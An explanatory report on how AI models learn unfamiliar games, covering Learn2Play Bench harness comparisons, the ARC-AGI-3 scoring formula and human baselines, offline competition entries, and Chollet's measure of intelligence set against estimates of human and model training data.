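They compared two methods. In one, the model wrote the code directly. In the other, it first listed the causes and effects it identified in the game, then turned the list into code. Four language models judged which result was closer to the original and were not told which method had produced each one. They chose the causal method's result 67% to 81% of the time for Qwen3-8B and 52% to 75% for QwQ-32B. For Qwen3-8B, the causal method won most often, 92% of the time, when the model had only the record. When the model also had a partial description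 to complete, direct writing won 62.5% of the time.

These results show which method was better, but they don't show whether either one recovered the rules, because a description can look very similar to the original and still get the one crucial collision wrong. The researchers acknowledge that the existing measures are inadequate. The models also couldn't run experiments, and ten frames of someone else's play may never include the event that would reveal a rule. This may be why models often confused two games about digging and falling boulders when they only had to name the game. TheoryCoder has an easier job in this respect because it can test its code by playing.

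### What a harness stores

A model can use its past experience only if that experience is in its input. The harness is the software that provides this input, including new observations, stores the model's notes and carries out its actions. The harness in Botos and colleagues' study kept the whole conversation, including the model's reasoning. In longer games, processing the whole conversation takes a lot of computation, and eventually it no longer fits in the input, so many harnesses keep a shorter record.

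*Learn2Play Bench*, published in October 2026, compared several ways of doing this on 20 new text games. Some rules contradict common sense so that models can't rely on what they already know. In an office game, for instance, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. Players get five attempts at most games and ten at the five hardest. The best possible score is usually 100. The table shows average scores over all attempts for two models, Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5.

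| Method | What it keeps from earlier attempts | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Nothing | 31.9 | 36.6 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | Routines taken from successful attempts | 37.0 | 37.8 |
| ReasoningBank | General lessons from successes and failures | 40.1 | 45.3 |
| Reflexion | The model's written reflections on each attempt | 40.4 | 48.8 |
| Memory | Complete records of moves and results | 48.0 | 48.2 |
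| EvoTest | Instructions and a small program, both revised after each attempt | 48.0 | 51.3 |
| OpenCode | The ongoing session, plus files and tools that the model can use as it likes | 50.2 | 53.8 |

The models were learning from the record of earlier attempts. With complete records, Kimi K3's scores rose by about 17 points between the early and late attempts, and Claude Opus 5's rose by about 11. Without any memory of earlier attempts (first row), Kimi K3's scores hardly changed, and Claude Opus 5's fell by about 5 points.

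Kimi K3 also improved more and reached higher peak scores with complete records than with any of the methods that summarise experience. This is probably because a summary can turn a hasty conclusion into a fixed rule and discard the evidence against it. In a game about making gems, EvoTest with Claude Opus 5 tried one combination of higher-grade gems, which failed. It then revised its instructions to ban all such combinations, including some that would have worked, and its score stayed at 83 out of 791.

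With Claude Opus 5, however, both EvoTest and Reflexion did slightly better than complete records. Claude Opus 5 also made a similar mistake in OpenCode, where the earlier moves were still available. After one failed combination, it ruled out combining gems of that grade and kept repeating a plan worth 426 points. Keeping the evidence lets a model correct a wrong rule, but only if it checks the rule against that evidence.

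The same model scored very differently depending on the harness. Claude Opus 5 averaged 62.3 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, instead of 53.8. GPT-5.6-SOL scored 41.1 in OpenCode and 54.8 in OpenAI's Codex. The researchers suggest that companies train their models to work in their own harnesses and design the harnesses to suit the models. A score in such a test therefore reflects both the model and the harness.

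### Comparing the agents with the best player and the average one

People seem to be narrowly ahead in the benchmark's main comparison, but the agent, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, did better over all attempts. The best human records had an average peak score of 84.3, compared with 81.8 for the agent.

| Player | Peak score | Average over all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Best human record for each game | 84.3 | 53.5 |
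| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 |
| Average of all human participants | 43.6 | 31.2 |

For the human figure of 84.3, the researchers took the player with the highest peak score in each game out of 21 to 30 college students, so the figure can combine results from up to 20 different people. The agents' figures average three runs per game, with no such selection. If people's scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of 25 players would be expected to score about 39 points above average, which is almost the entire gap between 43.6 and 84.3. That advantage would reflect both skill and luck.

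The average score for all participants, reported only in the appendix, is lower than the peak score of every agent tested except GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode. By this measure, the strongest agents learned these games far better than a typical student, though not better than the best student at each game.

The size of the gap is hard to interpret because the students and agents played under different conditions. Only the agents could use code. In a game about predicting a hidden machine's output, Claude Opus 5 wrote programs to work out the machine's rule and scored 100. Some students also seem to have lost interest. The two with the highest peak scores in that game ran between 17 and 40 tests in each of their first two attempts, but almost none in the last two.

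### Applying a learned rule when the game changes

In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout change between attempts while the rules stay the same, so a player who has only memorised a winning sequence should do badly. The researchers compared how many points scores rose per attempt in these games and in versions where nothing changed.

| Model and harness | Same game each time | Changed each time |
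|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| Kimi K3 in OpenCode | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in OpenCode | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash in OpenCode | 4.49 | 2.34 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max in OpenCode | 3.16 | 3.57 |
| GPT-5.6-SOL in Codex | 2.51 | 2.71 |

Claude Sonnet 5 learned fastest of these models when the game stayed the same and slowest when it changed, which suggests that much of what it learned was specific to one version of the game. The change hurt Claude Opus 5 much less. The small increases for Qwen and Codex may be noise, since each result comes from only three runs per game.

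The models played differently in a game about choosing dishes for a king, whose tastes stay the same while the menu changes. In three of its first five attempts, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at every banquet, although the king had already rejected dishes in that position. Kimi K3 compared the dishes the king had accepted, worked out that sourness and temperature didn't matter, and tested saltiness next. In one run, Claude Opus 5 inferred a rule based on five properties of the food and repeatedly scored 100 by applying it to new menus.

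A model can learn the rules of a game correctly and still plan badly. In a game about a haunted inn, Claude Opus 5 correctly stated which guests couldn't stay in which rooms or next to each other. It then gave each guest the first room that was safe at the time, which left no safe room for the last guest. On the next attempt, it kept some rooms free for the guests with the fewest options.

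## ARC-AGI-3: unfamiliar games scored by the number of moves

ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small puzzle games launched in March 2026, scores players by how many moves they take on each level, compared with people who were also new to the game. Players get no instructions and have to discover the aim as well as the rules. *Learn2Play Bench* instead scores players by the points they earn, which doesn't directly show how many moves they needed to learn a game.

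### From static puzzles to games

The AI researcher François Chollet started the ARC-AGI series in 2019 (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). Each ARC-AGI-1 task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The player has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format but harder rules, many of which combine several steps. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds on average for an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 task.

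The foundation, which Chollet set up with Mike Knoop, runs a yearly competition for open-source systems that work without internet access. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the 2025 winner scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at a cost of $0.20 per task. Yi-Chia Chen won in December 2026 with 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Commercial models, which can't enter, have scored slightly higher. ARC Prize's table of results lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5% and GPT-6.2 at 95.8%.

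But in the same table, GPT-5.6 scores only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, a model from November 2026, scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. The designer of a static puzzle has already picked examples that reveal the rule, but players of a game have to produce their own evidence, as in Wason's 2-4-6 task, and also plan. Part of GPT-5.6's low score, though, came from the harness, which kept deleting the model's reasoning.

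### One game, from the first move to the goal

The board in every ARC-AGI-3 game is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Players have at most seven actions: five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help. The designers tried to rely only on core knowledge, such as objects, simple geometry and basic physics. They left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green meaning "go".

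*Guessing Without Momentum* (Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes one of the public games, LS20. A small figure appears in the lower left corner of the screen, and another appears at a goal elsewhere on the board. A white plus lies on the floor. A new player might start by pressing keys to see what moves, then walk onto the plus because it stands out. This rotates the figure in the corner, which is a key. The player can enter the goal only if the key matches the goal's figure in shape, colour and orientation. On the first level, one rotation is enough. The screen flashes when the key matches, and the player walks to the goal and wins.

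On the second level the player has to turn the key three times with limited energy, and the refuelling stations each work only once. The third adds a tile that changes the key's colour, and strips that throw the player against the next wall. On the fourth the player also has to change the key's shape, and by the fifth the tile that turns the key moves. With six shapes, four colours and four orientations, there are 96 possible keys.

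Aioanei and colleagues compared four plays by an open-weight model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, with recordings of six people who finished all seven levels. On the first level, people took 13 to 39 moves and the model took 21 to 46. Only one of the model's plays got past the fifth level. It took 152 moves on that level, while people took 49 to 144.

In one play, the model in an earlier version of the researchers' competition entry won the first level while misunderstanding how it worked. It stepped on the plus, noticed the flash and concluded that it had collected the plus, when it had actually turned the key. It then walked to the goal, which opened. The goal would have opened under either explanation, so winning didn't show that the model was right. In nine of 18 human plays, the player turned the key again before going to the goal. This used extra moves but gave the player a second look at what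 the plus does. Aioanei and colleagues suggest that a drive to understand may explain this, though they acknowledge that the recordings can't establish the players' motives.

Wins of this kind also misled the best commercial models of spring 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces. In the game ka59, Claude Opus 4.7 won the first level in 37 moves on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required the real mechanic, matching shapes and pushing, and the model never recovered. The most common failure was identifying what an action did but not how to use it to win. In another game, Opus 4.7 had found by its sixth move that one key rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never worked out that it could combine them to copy the target picture. GPT-5.5 mistook LS20 for the arcade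 game Breakout.

### The scoring formula

If the human baseline for a level is h moves and the player takes a moves, the score for that level is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

A player who takes 40 moves on a level with a baseline of 20 scores (20/40)², or 25%. Without the squaring, the score would be 50%, which the foundation considers too generous to players who try things blindly. To save money, the foundation stops an AI player once it has made five times the baseline number of moves on a level, since by then it could score at most 4%.

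ARC Prize's current documentation caps a level's score at 1.15, which a player reaches by using about 7% fewer moves than the baseline. (The formula printed in the foundation's paper puts the cap inside the square, which would allow 1.32, but the paper's text also gives the maximum as 115%.)

Later levels count for more, because each level's weight is its number. For a game with n levels, of which the player completes the first k, the score is

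E = min( Σ<sub>l=1…k</sub> l / Σ<sub>l=1…n</sub> l , Σ<sub>l=1…k</sub> l·S<sub>l</sub> / Σ<sub>l=1…n</sub> l )

The first term stops a player from making up for unfinished levels by using few moves on the others. The overall score is the average over all games.

In a game with six levels, the weights add up to 21. A player who matches the baseline on the first five levels and uses twice as many moves as the baseline on the last scores (15 + 6 × 0.25)/21, or 79%. Reaching the cap on the first five levels would raise that score to 89%. A player can therefore score 100% without matching the baseline on every level, because fast levels can make up for slow ones.

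The score counts only moves. Thinking, writing code and rereading the record don't affect it, so an agent does better to search its record for an answer than to use another move on a test, as *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) points out. The score therefore measures only sample efficiency in moves.

The baseline for each level used to be the second-best person's number of moves, and the score was capped at 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline was changed to the median person's number of moves because, on at least one level, players had to make an early choice without being able to tell which option was shorter, so a lucky guess could set the standard for everyone else. The foundation says that the new baseline and a higher cap together raised scores by only about half a percentage point, but the effect on a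 single level can be far larger. If five people finish a level in 12, 15, 20, 26 and 40 moves, the old baseline is 15 and the new one is 20. An AI that takes 20 moves would have scored 56% and now scores 100%.

### Who the human baseline describes

The foundation tested 458 members of the public in San Francisco, in 90-minute sessions. (Its paper, which covers all 414 candidate games, reports 486 people.) Participants received about $130 each, plus $5 for every game they finished. About ten people tried each game, with one attempt each. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes.

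The foundation describes the games as "100% solvable by humans", which means that at least two people finished each game. But in the public data, people finished the whole game in only 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten people who tried r11l finished it, while two of 14 finished bp35 and two of 12 finished sp80.

The median counts only the people who completed the level, so on later levels it leaves out many of those who started. When an even number of people finished, the baseline is the slower of the middle two. On the last level of bp35 and of sp80, only two people finished, so the baseline is the slower of them. The baseline therefore describes a typical successful player, who is considerably better than a typical player. OpenAI estimated from the logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

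Some of the testers who failed could probably have succeeded if they had kept trying. They could spend 20 minutes on a game before the staff asked them to wrap up, but the median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, so many people seem to have given up early. They were paid for each game they finished, which gave them a reason to save time but not moves. A more patient group might have set a harder standard.

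### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in March 2026, at 0.5%. The table shows some later results on hidden games, as reported by ARC Prize and Faisal. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only what the model writes in its replies. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long conversations.

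| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Headlines that compare GPT-5.6's 7.8% with GPT-6's 99.9% use scores from two different harnesses. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which is still a very large gain. The ranking of models also depends on the harness. Claude Fable 5.2 is well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard harness but slightly behind it with the adapter.

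GPT-6 Astra was the first model to need fewer moves than people. With the adapter and its highest reasoning setting, it beat the baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer moves per level on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. (This run scored 98.6%. The 99.9% came from a run with a lower reasoning setting.)

The foundation found that once a leading model has worked out the rules, it generally uses about as few moves as a person. The foundation had expected that even an AI that could finish the games would need many more moves than people, because it would have to explore more. By contrast, the open-weight models that Botos and colleagues tested in May found their first wins quickly but then wasted moves.

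In its notes, Astra invented a shorthand for each game, with entries such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for the player's position, load and direction. In another harness, where it could run code, it wrote a separate program for each part of a maze game, covering route-finding, combat, the guards' movements and checking its predictions against the board. The human testers had neither code nor a notepad, so the foundation treats results from that harness as measuring the model and its tools together.

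### Why memory settings matter so much

*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems that OpenAI found with the official harness when it looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in July. One was that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but it had to work out the game again each time.

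The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A board has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, only about 42 boards would fit. In LS20, all six people who finished the game needed at least 45 moves for the second level. A model that played as well as they did would have lost its record of the first level before it finished the second.

OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old messages instead of losing them. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but the foundation found the same effect in its own test of GPT-6 Astra. The costs below are the foundation's totals divided by the 55 games in the test set.

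| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Cost per game | Provider adapter | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $475 | 98.6% | $315 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $678 | 98.4% | $330 |
| High | 54.8% | $740 | 99.9% | $342 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $874 | 98.4% | $351 |
| Low | 17.5% | $694 | 98.0% | $387 |
| None | 35.2% | $905 | 96.7% | $426 |

How much the model thinks before each move hardly affects its results with the adapter, but matters a great deal on the standard harness, presumably because there the model has to make up for what it has forgotten. Oddly, no reasoning beats low reasoning on the standard harness. This may be because a model with its hidden reasoning switched off thinks in its replies, which the harness keeps.

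Preserving hidden reasoning doesn't seem to explain all of the improvement. The model in the last row had reasoning switched off, so it should have had little to preserve, yet its score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. Better handling of the long record probably accounts for much of that rise.

The adapter seems to give the fairer comparison with people, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier. The foundation defends the standard harness by arguing that it treats all companies' models alike and that a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. It now publishes both scores.

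### What a game costs

The foundation puts the cost of a human tester at $115 per session of about nine games, or $12.78 per game attempted. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $342 per game, about 27 times as much.

But people fail most of their attempts, while the model almost never failed. If testers finish 42% of games, each finished game costs about $30 in attendance fees plus the $5 bonus, so the model is only about ten times as expensive. The difference may be even smaller, because the 42% comes from the public games and the hidden ones are harder.

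The foundation also estimates that a tester's brain would use less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity per game. This is a poor comparison with $342, because the price of using a model also covers chips, buildings, staff and profit.

### Harnesses that turn rules into programs

Other researchers have built harnesses specifically for discovering rules. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the model write its current understanding of the game as a program, much as TheoryCoder does. The harness runs every past move through the program and lists the moves whose results the program gets wrong. Once the program predicts every past move correctly, the model can use it to search for a route to the goal without making any moves in the game. The harness then carries out the plan one move at a time and stops as soon as the board differs from the prediction.

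On the third level of LS20, for example, the program predicts that the key will stay orange when the player steps on a new tile. The key turns blue instead, so the plan stops and the model has to add a rule about colour.

With this harness, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% on the 25 public games, compared with 58.7% in Claude Code. Zeng and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest public games, removing one part of the harness at a time. The model scored 72.9% with the full harness, 58.8% when it wrote the rules in prose instead of code, and 59.2% without the planning tools. Its score fell most, to 52.4%, when it no longer stopped at wrong predictions. In one such run of LS20, the model assumed it could reuse the refuelling stations. It carried on for 42 moves after the first sign that it was wrong, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy.

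*Memento 3* (2026) describes another agent, which finished all the public games in 7,518 moves, against a human baseline of 17,135. The foundation doesn't count scores on public games as progress, because designers can study those games and because they are easier than the hidden ones. Its paper also shows that a harness can transfer badly between games. Researchers at Duke University built one using three of the games, and the foundation tried it on others. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game, bp35, which is also one of the two that the fewest people finished.

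### How the offline entries test their ideas

Entries in the ARC Prize 2026 competition can't use commercial models, because ARC Prize doesn't allow internet access during the evaluation. On ARC-AGI-3, each entry has nine hours on a single graphics processor to play 110 hidden games. Aioanei and colleagues' entry plays ten at a time, which gives each game about 48 minutes.

The research group Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, according to Faisal's report of the results announced on 4 December. Nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize. Tufa Labs had also won the competition's first milestone prize in the summer with an entry called The Duck, which plays by writing and running Python code. The team found that the model played worse when given handmade tools, according to ARC Prize (2026).

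*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, which is separate from the final ranking. The entry uses a heavily compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The model tests each idea about a rule with a short batch of moves, then records in files whether the idea was confirmed or ruled out, along with any code it may reuse. The files remain when the conversation gets too long and the model has to start afresh.

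In LS20, a model could test the hypothesis that it had collected the plus by stepping off the tile and back on. The hypothesis remains possible if the plus is gone, but if the key turns again, the model can record it as ruled out and avoid wasting moves on it later. Frieder credits the score to many parts of the system together, including extra reinforcement learning, so it isn't clear how much the testing contributed.

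Aioanei and colleagues examined this more directly with their own entry, which scored 34.38%. They went back to moments where the model had overlooked something in its own data and sampled new replies. Advising the model to check its work didn't help, but telling it the fact it had missed did. In one game, its next step then matched that of a successful play in 15 of 16 replies, compared with 7 or 8 of 16 when they added nothing. But when they included such notes in a broader package of help and tested the package over whole games, the average score barely changed (19.19 against 18.84).

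They also found that it is easy to give a fix too much credit. They restored four failed plays at a chosen point and let the model continue ten times from each without help. It completed the level in 19 of the 40 continuations, so a researcher who had added a fix and tried once might well have concluded that the fix worked.

Finally, they trained the model further. It then checked its rules far more often but completed fewer levels within the same time limits. A check takes computing time even when it uses no moves, and an entry with 48 minutes per game doesn't have time for many checks that leave its plan unchanged.

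## Counting what each learner already knew

GPT-6 Astra learns the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than the median successful person. But its developers had trained it on a vast amount of text before it played them, and the person had spent decades among objects, puzzles and other people. Any ranking of learners by sample efficiency depends on how much of this earlier experience is counted.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

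François Chollet tackled this problem in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the 2019 paper that introduced the first ARC puzzles. He argued that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence because, as ARC Prize summarises the point, developers can "buy" skill with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge. He instead defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it started with, what it experienced and how far it had to generalise. In slightly simplified notation, his formula is

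I = average over tasks T of [ ω<sub>T</sub> θ<sub>T</sub> Σ<sub>C</sub> p<sub>C</sub> × GD<sub>T,C</sub> / (P<sub>T</sub> + E<sub>T,C</sub>) ]

Here θ<sub>T</sub> is the skill level the learner has to reach on task T, and ω<sub>T</sub> is how much the task matters to whoever is measuring. C is a curriculum, one possible course of experience that gets the learner to that level, and p<sub>C</sub> is its probability. In the fraction, GD is the generalisation difficulty, P is the priors and E is the experience.

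Chollet defines all three by the length of computer programs. H(S) is the length in bits of the shortest program S that performs the task at the required level. H(S | K) is how many bits that program still needs if K is already available. Then

P = [H(S) − H(S | start)] / H(S)

E = Σ<sub>t</sub> [H(S | state<sub>t</sub>) − H(S | state<sub>t</sub>, data<sub>t</sub>)] / H(S)

GD = H(S | training solution, start) / H(S)

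Priors are the share of the solution that the learner had at the start. Experience is the share that new data supplied at each step, so irrelevant or already known data does not count. The training solution is the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the full solution missing from that program and the learner's starting state combined. It is high when the test requires much more than the training examples did.

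Suppose the shortest program for playing a new game takes 100 bits. Two learners reach the same score, and the examples give each of them 30 bits of the solution. The first started with 10 bits, which left 60 that were in neither its starting state nor the examples. Chollet's measure divides what was left by the sum of what the learner started with and what the examples gave it, so the first learner gets 0.6/(0.1 + 0.3), or 1.5. The second learner's designer had built in 50 bits, which left 20, so it gets 0.2/(0.5 + 0.3), or 0.25. By this measure, the first learner did six times as well. A program that started with the entire solution would get zero, however well it played.

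Nobody can calculate these numbers for a person or a large model. Researchers can measure skill, but they have no general method for finding the shortest program for a task. They can only find short ones, which give upper limits on H. They also can't list everything a person knows before a game begins, and they have to use judgment to choose the tasks and their weights. ARC-AGI partly avoids these problems by using tasks that require only core knowledge, in the hope that all players start with similar priors. ARC-AGI-3 also uses moves as a proxy for experience.

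Even a perfect measurement wouldn't settle whether Chollet's definition of intelligence is right. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critical dialogue about his paper, accepts that efficient skill acquisition is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people intuitively mean by the word.

Chollet's formula doesn't include the volume of text a model has processed, though people often cite it in arguments about pretraining. A trillion words about cooking and football would raise a model's priors for a grid game only if they shortened the program it still had to find. Lifetime totals are therefore a crude substitute for what Chollet wanted to count, though they are much easier to estimate.

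### Words

Children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, according to an estimate that the organisers of the BabyLM competition took from day-long recordings of families. At that rate, a person has heard 40 to 140 million words by the age of 20. Reading for an hour a day from the age of 10, at 240 words a minute, would add about 50 million, for a total of roughly 100 to 200 million.

Leading companies generally don't publish the equivalent figure for their models, but Alibaba reported in 2025 that it had trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one, and at three-quarters of a word each, that is about 27 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many as a 20-year-old has encountered. The training data includes text in 119 languages and dialects and a lot of computer code, so a large part of it is probably of little use in any one game.

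BabyLM, which began in 2023, tests how much of this text a model needs to learn a language. Entrants train models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder category, much of it transcribed speech and children's books. In the first year, the winning model scored higher overall than models trained on trillions of words.

The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, learned to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. After training on 100 million words, it picked the grammatical sentence out of a pair about 86% of the time. On a test of basic knowledge about the physical and social world, it scored about 58%, where guessing would score 50%. A human-sized amount of text seems to be enough to learn most of a language's grammar, but not much about the world the language describes.

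The word limit also left some of the training uncounted. Many successful entries trained on the same text repeatedly, and the organisers found in 2024 that scores rose with the amount of computation. For 2025, they limited models to ten passes through the text. People hear very little of the same speech twice, though they may replay some of it in memory.

BabyLM is only indirect evidence about games. It shows that a model can learn grammar from far less text than companies use, but such a model might still be unable to pick up a new rule from its input. The regression experiments described earlier suggest that the ability to pick up new rules depends on the variety of the training tasks, and 100 million words may not contain enough variety.

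### What comes in through the senses

People learn from much more than words. Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits per second, or about 2.5 megabytes per second for two eyes. Over 20 years, at 16 waking hours a day, a person would receive about 10<sup>15</sup> bytes. Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, come to 1.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> bytes. By this count, the person has taken in about seven times as much data as the model, rather than 100,000 times less. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has used a similar calculation to argue that a four-year-old has seen as much data as the largest language models have read.

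The comparison counts all bytes equally, though some are more useful than others. Most of what the eyes send is nearly the same as what they sent a moment earlier. Children born blind miss nearly all of these bytes and still learn to talk and reason. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that human behaviour, from typing to playing video games, reflects only about 10 bits per second. Twenty years at that rate is about half a gigabyte, and by that count the model would again have had more data than a person, by a factor of more than 200,000. But 10 bits per second is probably too low as a measure of experience, because people may learn a good deal that doesn't show in their behaviour from moment to moment.

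Counting sensory experience also changes the comparison between people and networks trained on a single game. DeepMind's 2015 network played each Atari game for about 926 hours. People learned the games in minutes, but a 20-year-old has already been awake for about 117,000 hours. A baby reaches 926 waking hours at three or four months, and no baby of that age can play Frostbite. If the question is how well a learner does with no earlier experience, the network should be compared with the baby.

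The table compares an adult, a pretrained model and a deep Q-network on three counts. The numbers of moves are medians for Zelda from Botos and colleagues' experiment, and the pretrained model in that row is DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In the other two rows, the pretrained model is Qwen3 and the deep Q-network is the 2015 Atari network, which received small greyscale pictures 15 times per second of play.

| What counts as experience | Person aged 20 | Pretrained model | Deep Q-network | Who used least |
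|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves in the new game | 62 | 54 | 23,940 | The pretrained model, narrowly |
| Words | 100–200 million | 27 trillion | None | The deep Q-network |
| Bytes of visual or text input | 10<sup>15</sup> | 1.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 3.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> | The deep Q-network |

The network ranks last by the first count and best by the other two. The person ranks last only when the count includes everything the eyes send. None of these rankings is wrong, but they answer different questions. The number of moves helps predict how a finished system will cope with an unfamiliar situation, while the lifetime totals are needed to work out how to build a learner from scratch.

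### Evolution as pretraining

People often defend the models by arguing that a newborn isn't blank either. Hundreds of millions of years of natural selection shaped its brain, so pretraining might correspond to evolution and childhood together. On this view, it is unfair to count the trillions of words a model was trained on but not what people inherited from evolution.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador pointed out a limit to this comparison in a 2019 paper, *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. There are four possible letters, so each carries at most 2 bits, and the whole genome holds at most about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons and at least 10<sup>14</sup> connections. Naming the target of one connection among 10<sup>11</sup> neurons takes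 about 37 bits, so a full wiring list would need at least 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits. That is about 600,000 times what the genome could hold, even if all of it described the brain.

Evolution therefore can't have stored detailed knowledge the way pretraining does. The largest Qwen3 model has 235 billion weights, which take up 470 gigabytes at two bytes each, over 600 times the capacity of the genome. A person isn't born knowing what a key looks like, but a language model starts a game with a lot of information about keys, doors and video games.

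But Zador still thinks evolution contributes a lot. He thinks that much animal behaviour is innate, and that the genome holds compact rules for wiring a brain instead of a list of connections. In 2024, he and colleagues tested this idea by compressing the weights of trained artificial networks into smaller sets of wiring rules. Before any further training, networks rebuilt from these rules could perform nearly as well as fully trained ones, even when the rules were several orders of magnitude smaller than the original weights.

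A small amount of inherited information can also save a learner a lot of experience. EMPA's language for describing games would fit in a tiny fraction of the genome, yet it is the main reason EMPA needs hundreds of moves instead of hundreds of thousands. The expectations about objects and agents that some psychologists attribute to infants could be similarly compact.

Chollet's formula counts the contents of a learner's starting state against it, regardless of how long that state took to produce. By that standard, evolution gives people some valuable priors but can't have given them anything like the contents of a pretrained model. The comparison is less clear for an adult, who also has 20 years of learning, which the formula includes in the adult's priors just as it includes pretraining in a model's.

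### Whether a "new" game is new to the learner

All these counts assume that the test is unfamiliar, but there is good evidence that ARC puzzles no longer are. People see an ARC grid as coloured squares, while a language model receives it as rows of digits. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in 2025, the prompts did not mention ARC or colours. Yet the model wrote "Target is Green (3)" in its reasoning and identified 6 as magenta. Both match ARC's colour code, although nothing about the digits suggests those colours. *ARC Prize 2025* convincingly concludes that ARC data was well represented in what the model had learned.

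The public puzzles use the same colour code, so the model may have learned it there without seeing the hidden puzzles or their answers. The foundation worries that a model can become so familiar with the public puzzles, and others like them, that little in the hidden ones is new to it. It calls this "knowledge overfitting". It says in ARC Prize (2025) that it doesn't know how much this raised scores or whether companies did it on purpose.

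The foundation says human reasoning is not bound to knowledge in the same way, but that seems too generous to people. Players in Dubey and colleagues' experiment took 11 times as long to finish a simple platform game once it no longer looked or behaved like anything they knew.

*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, a post by a researcher who trains small networks on ARC, goes further and argues that language models learn to solve ARC puzzles in particular, not to reason in general, and that their gains probably depend on how many artificial ARC-like puzzles companies train them on. Its main evidence is that models which did well on ARC-AGI-1 did badly on ARC-AGI-2 when it came out, although the format was the same. But ARC-AGI-2 was meant to be harder, and people take about ten times as long over it, so a general reasoner's score would have fallen too. The post's claim that language models aren't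 sample-efficient "in any way" also fits poorly with the ARC-AGI-3 results of autumn 2026, when several models finished hidden games in about as few moves as people.

Hidden test sets protect against memorised answers, some better than others. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 semi-private puzzles, which could have leaked because the foundation has sent them to commercial models through the companies' own servers. Another 120 are fully private and are used only to test competition entries that run offline. Neither set prevents a company from writing thousands of similar puzzles and training on those. A company could do the same for ARC-AGI-3, whose hidden games share their controls, grid and general style with 25 public ones. Without access to the training data, outsiders can't tell how much of a model's improvement came from practice on games of this kind.

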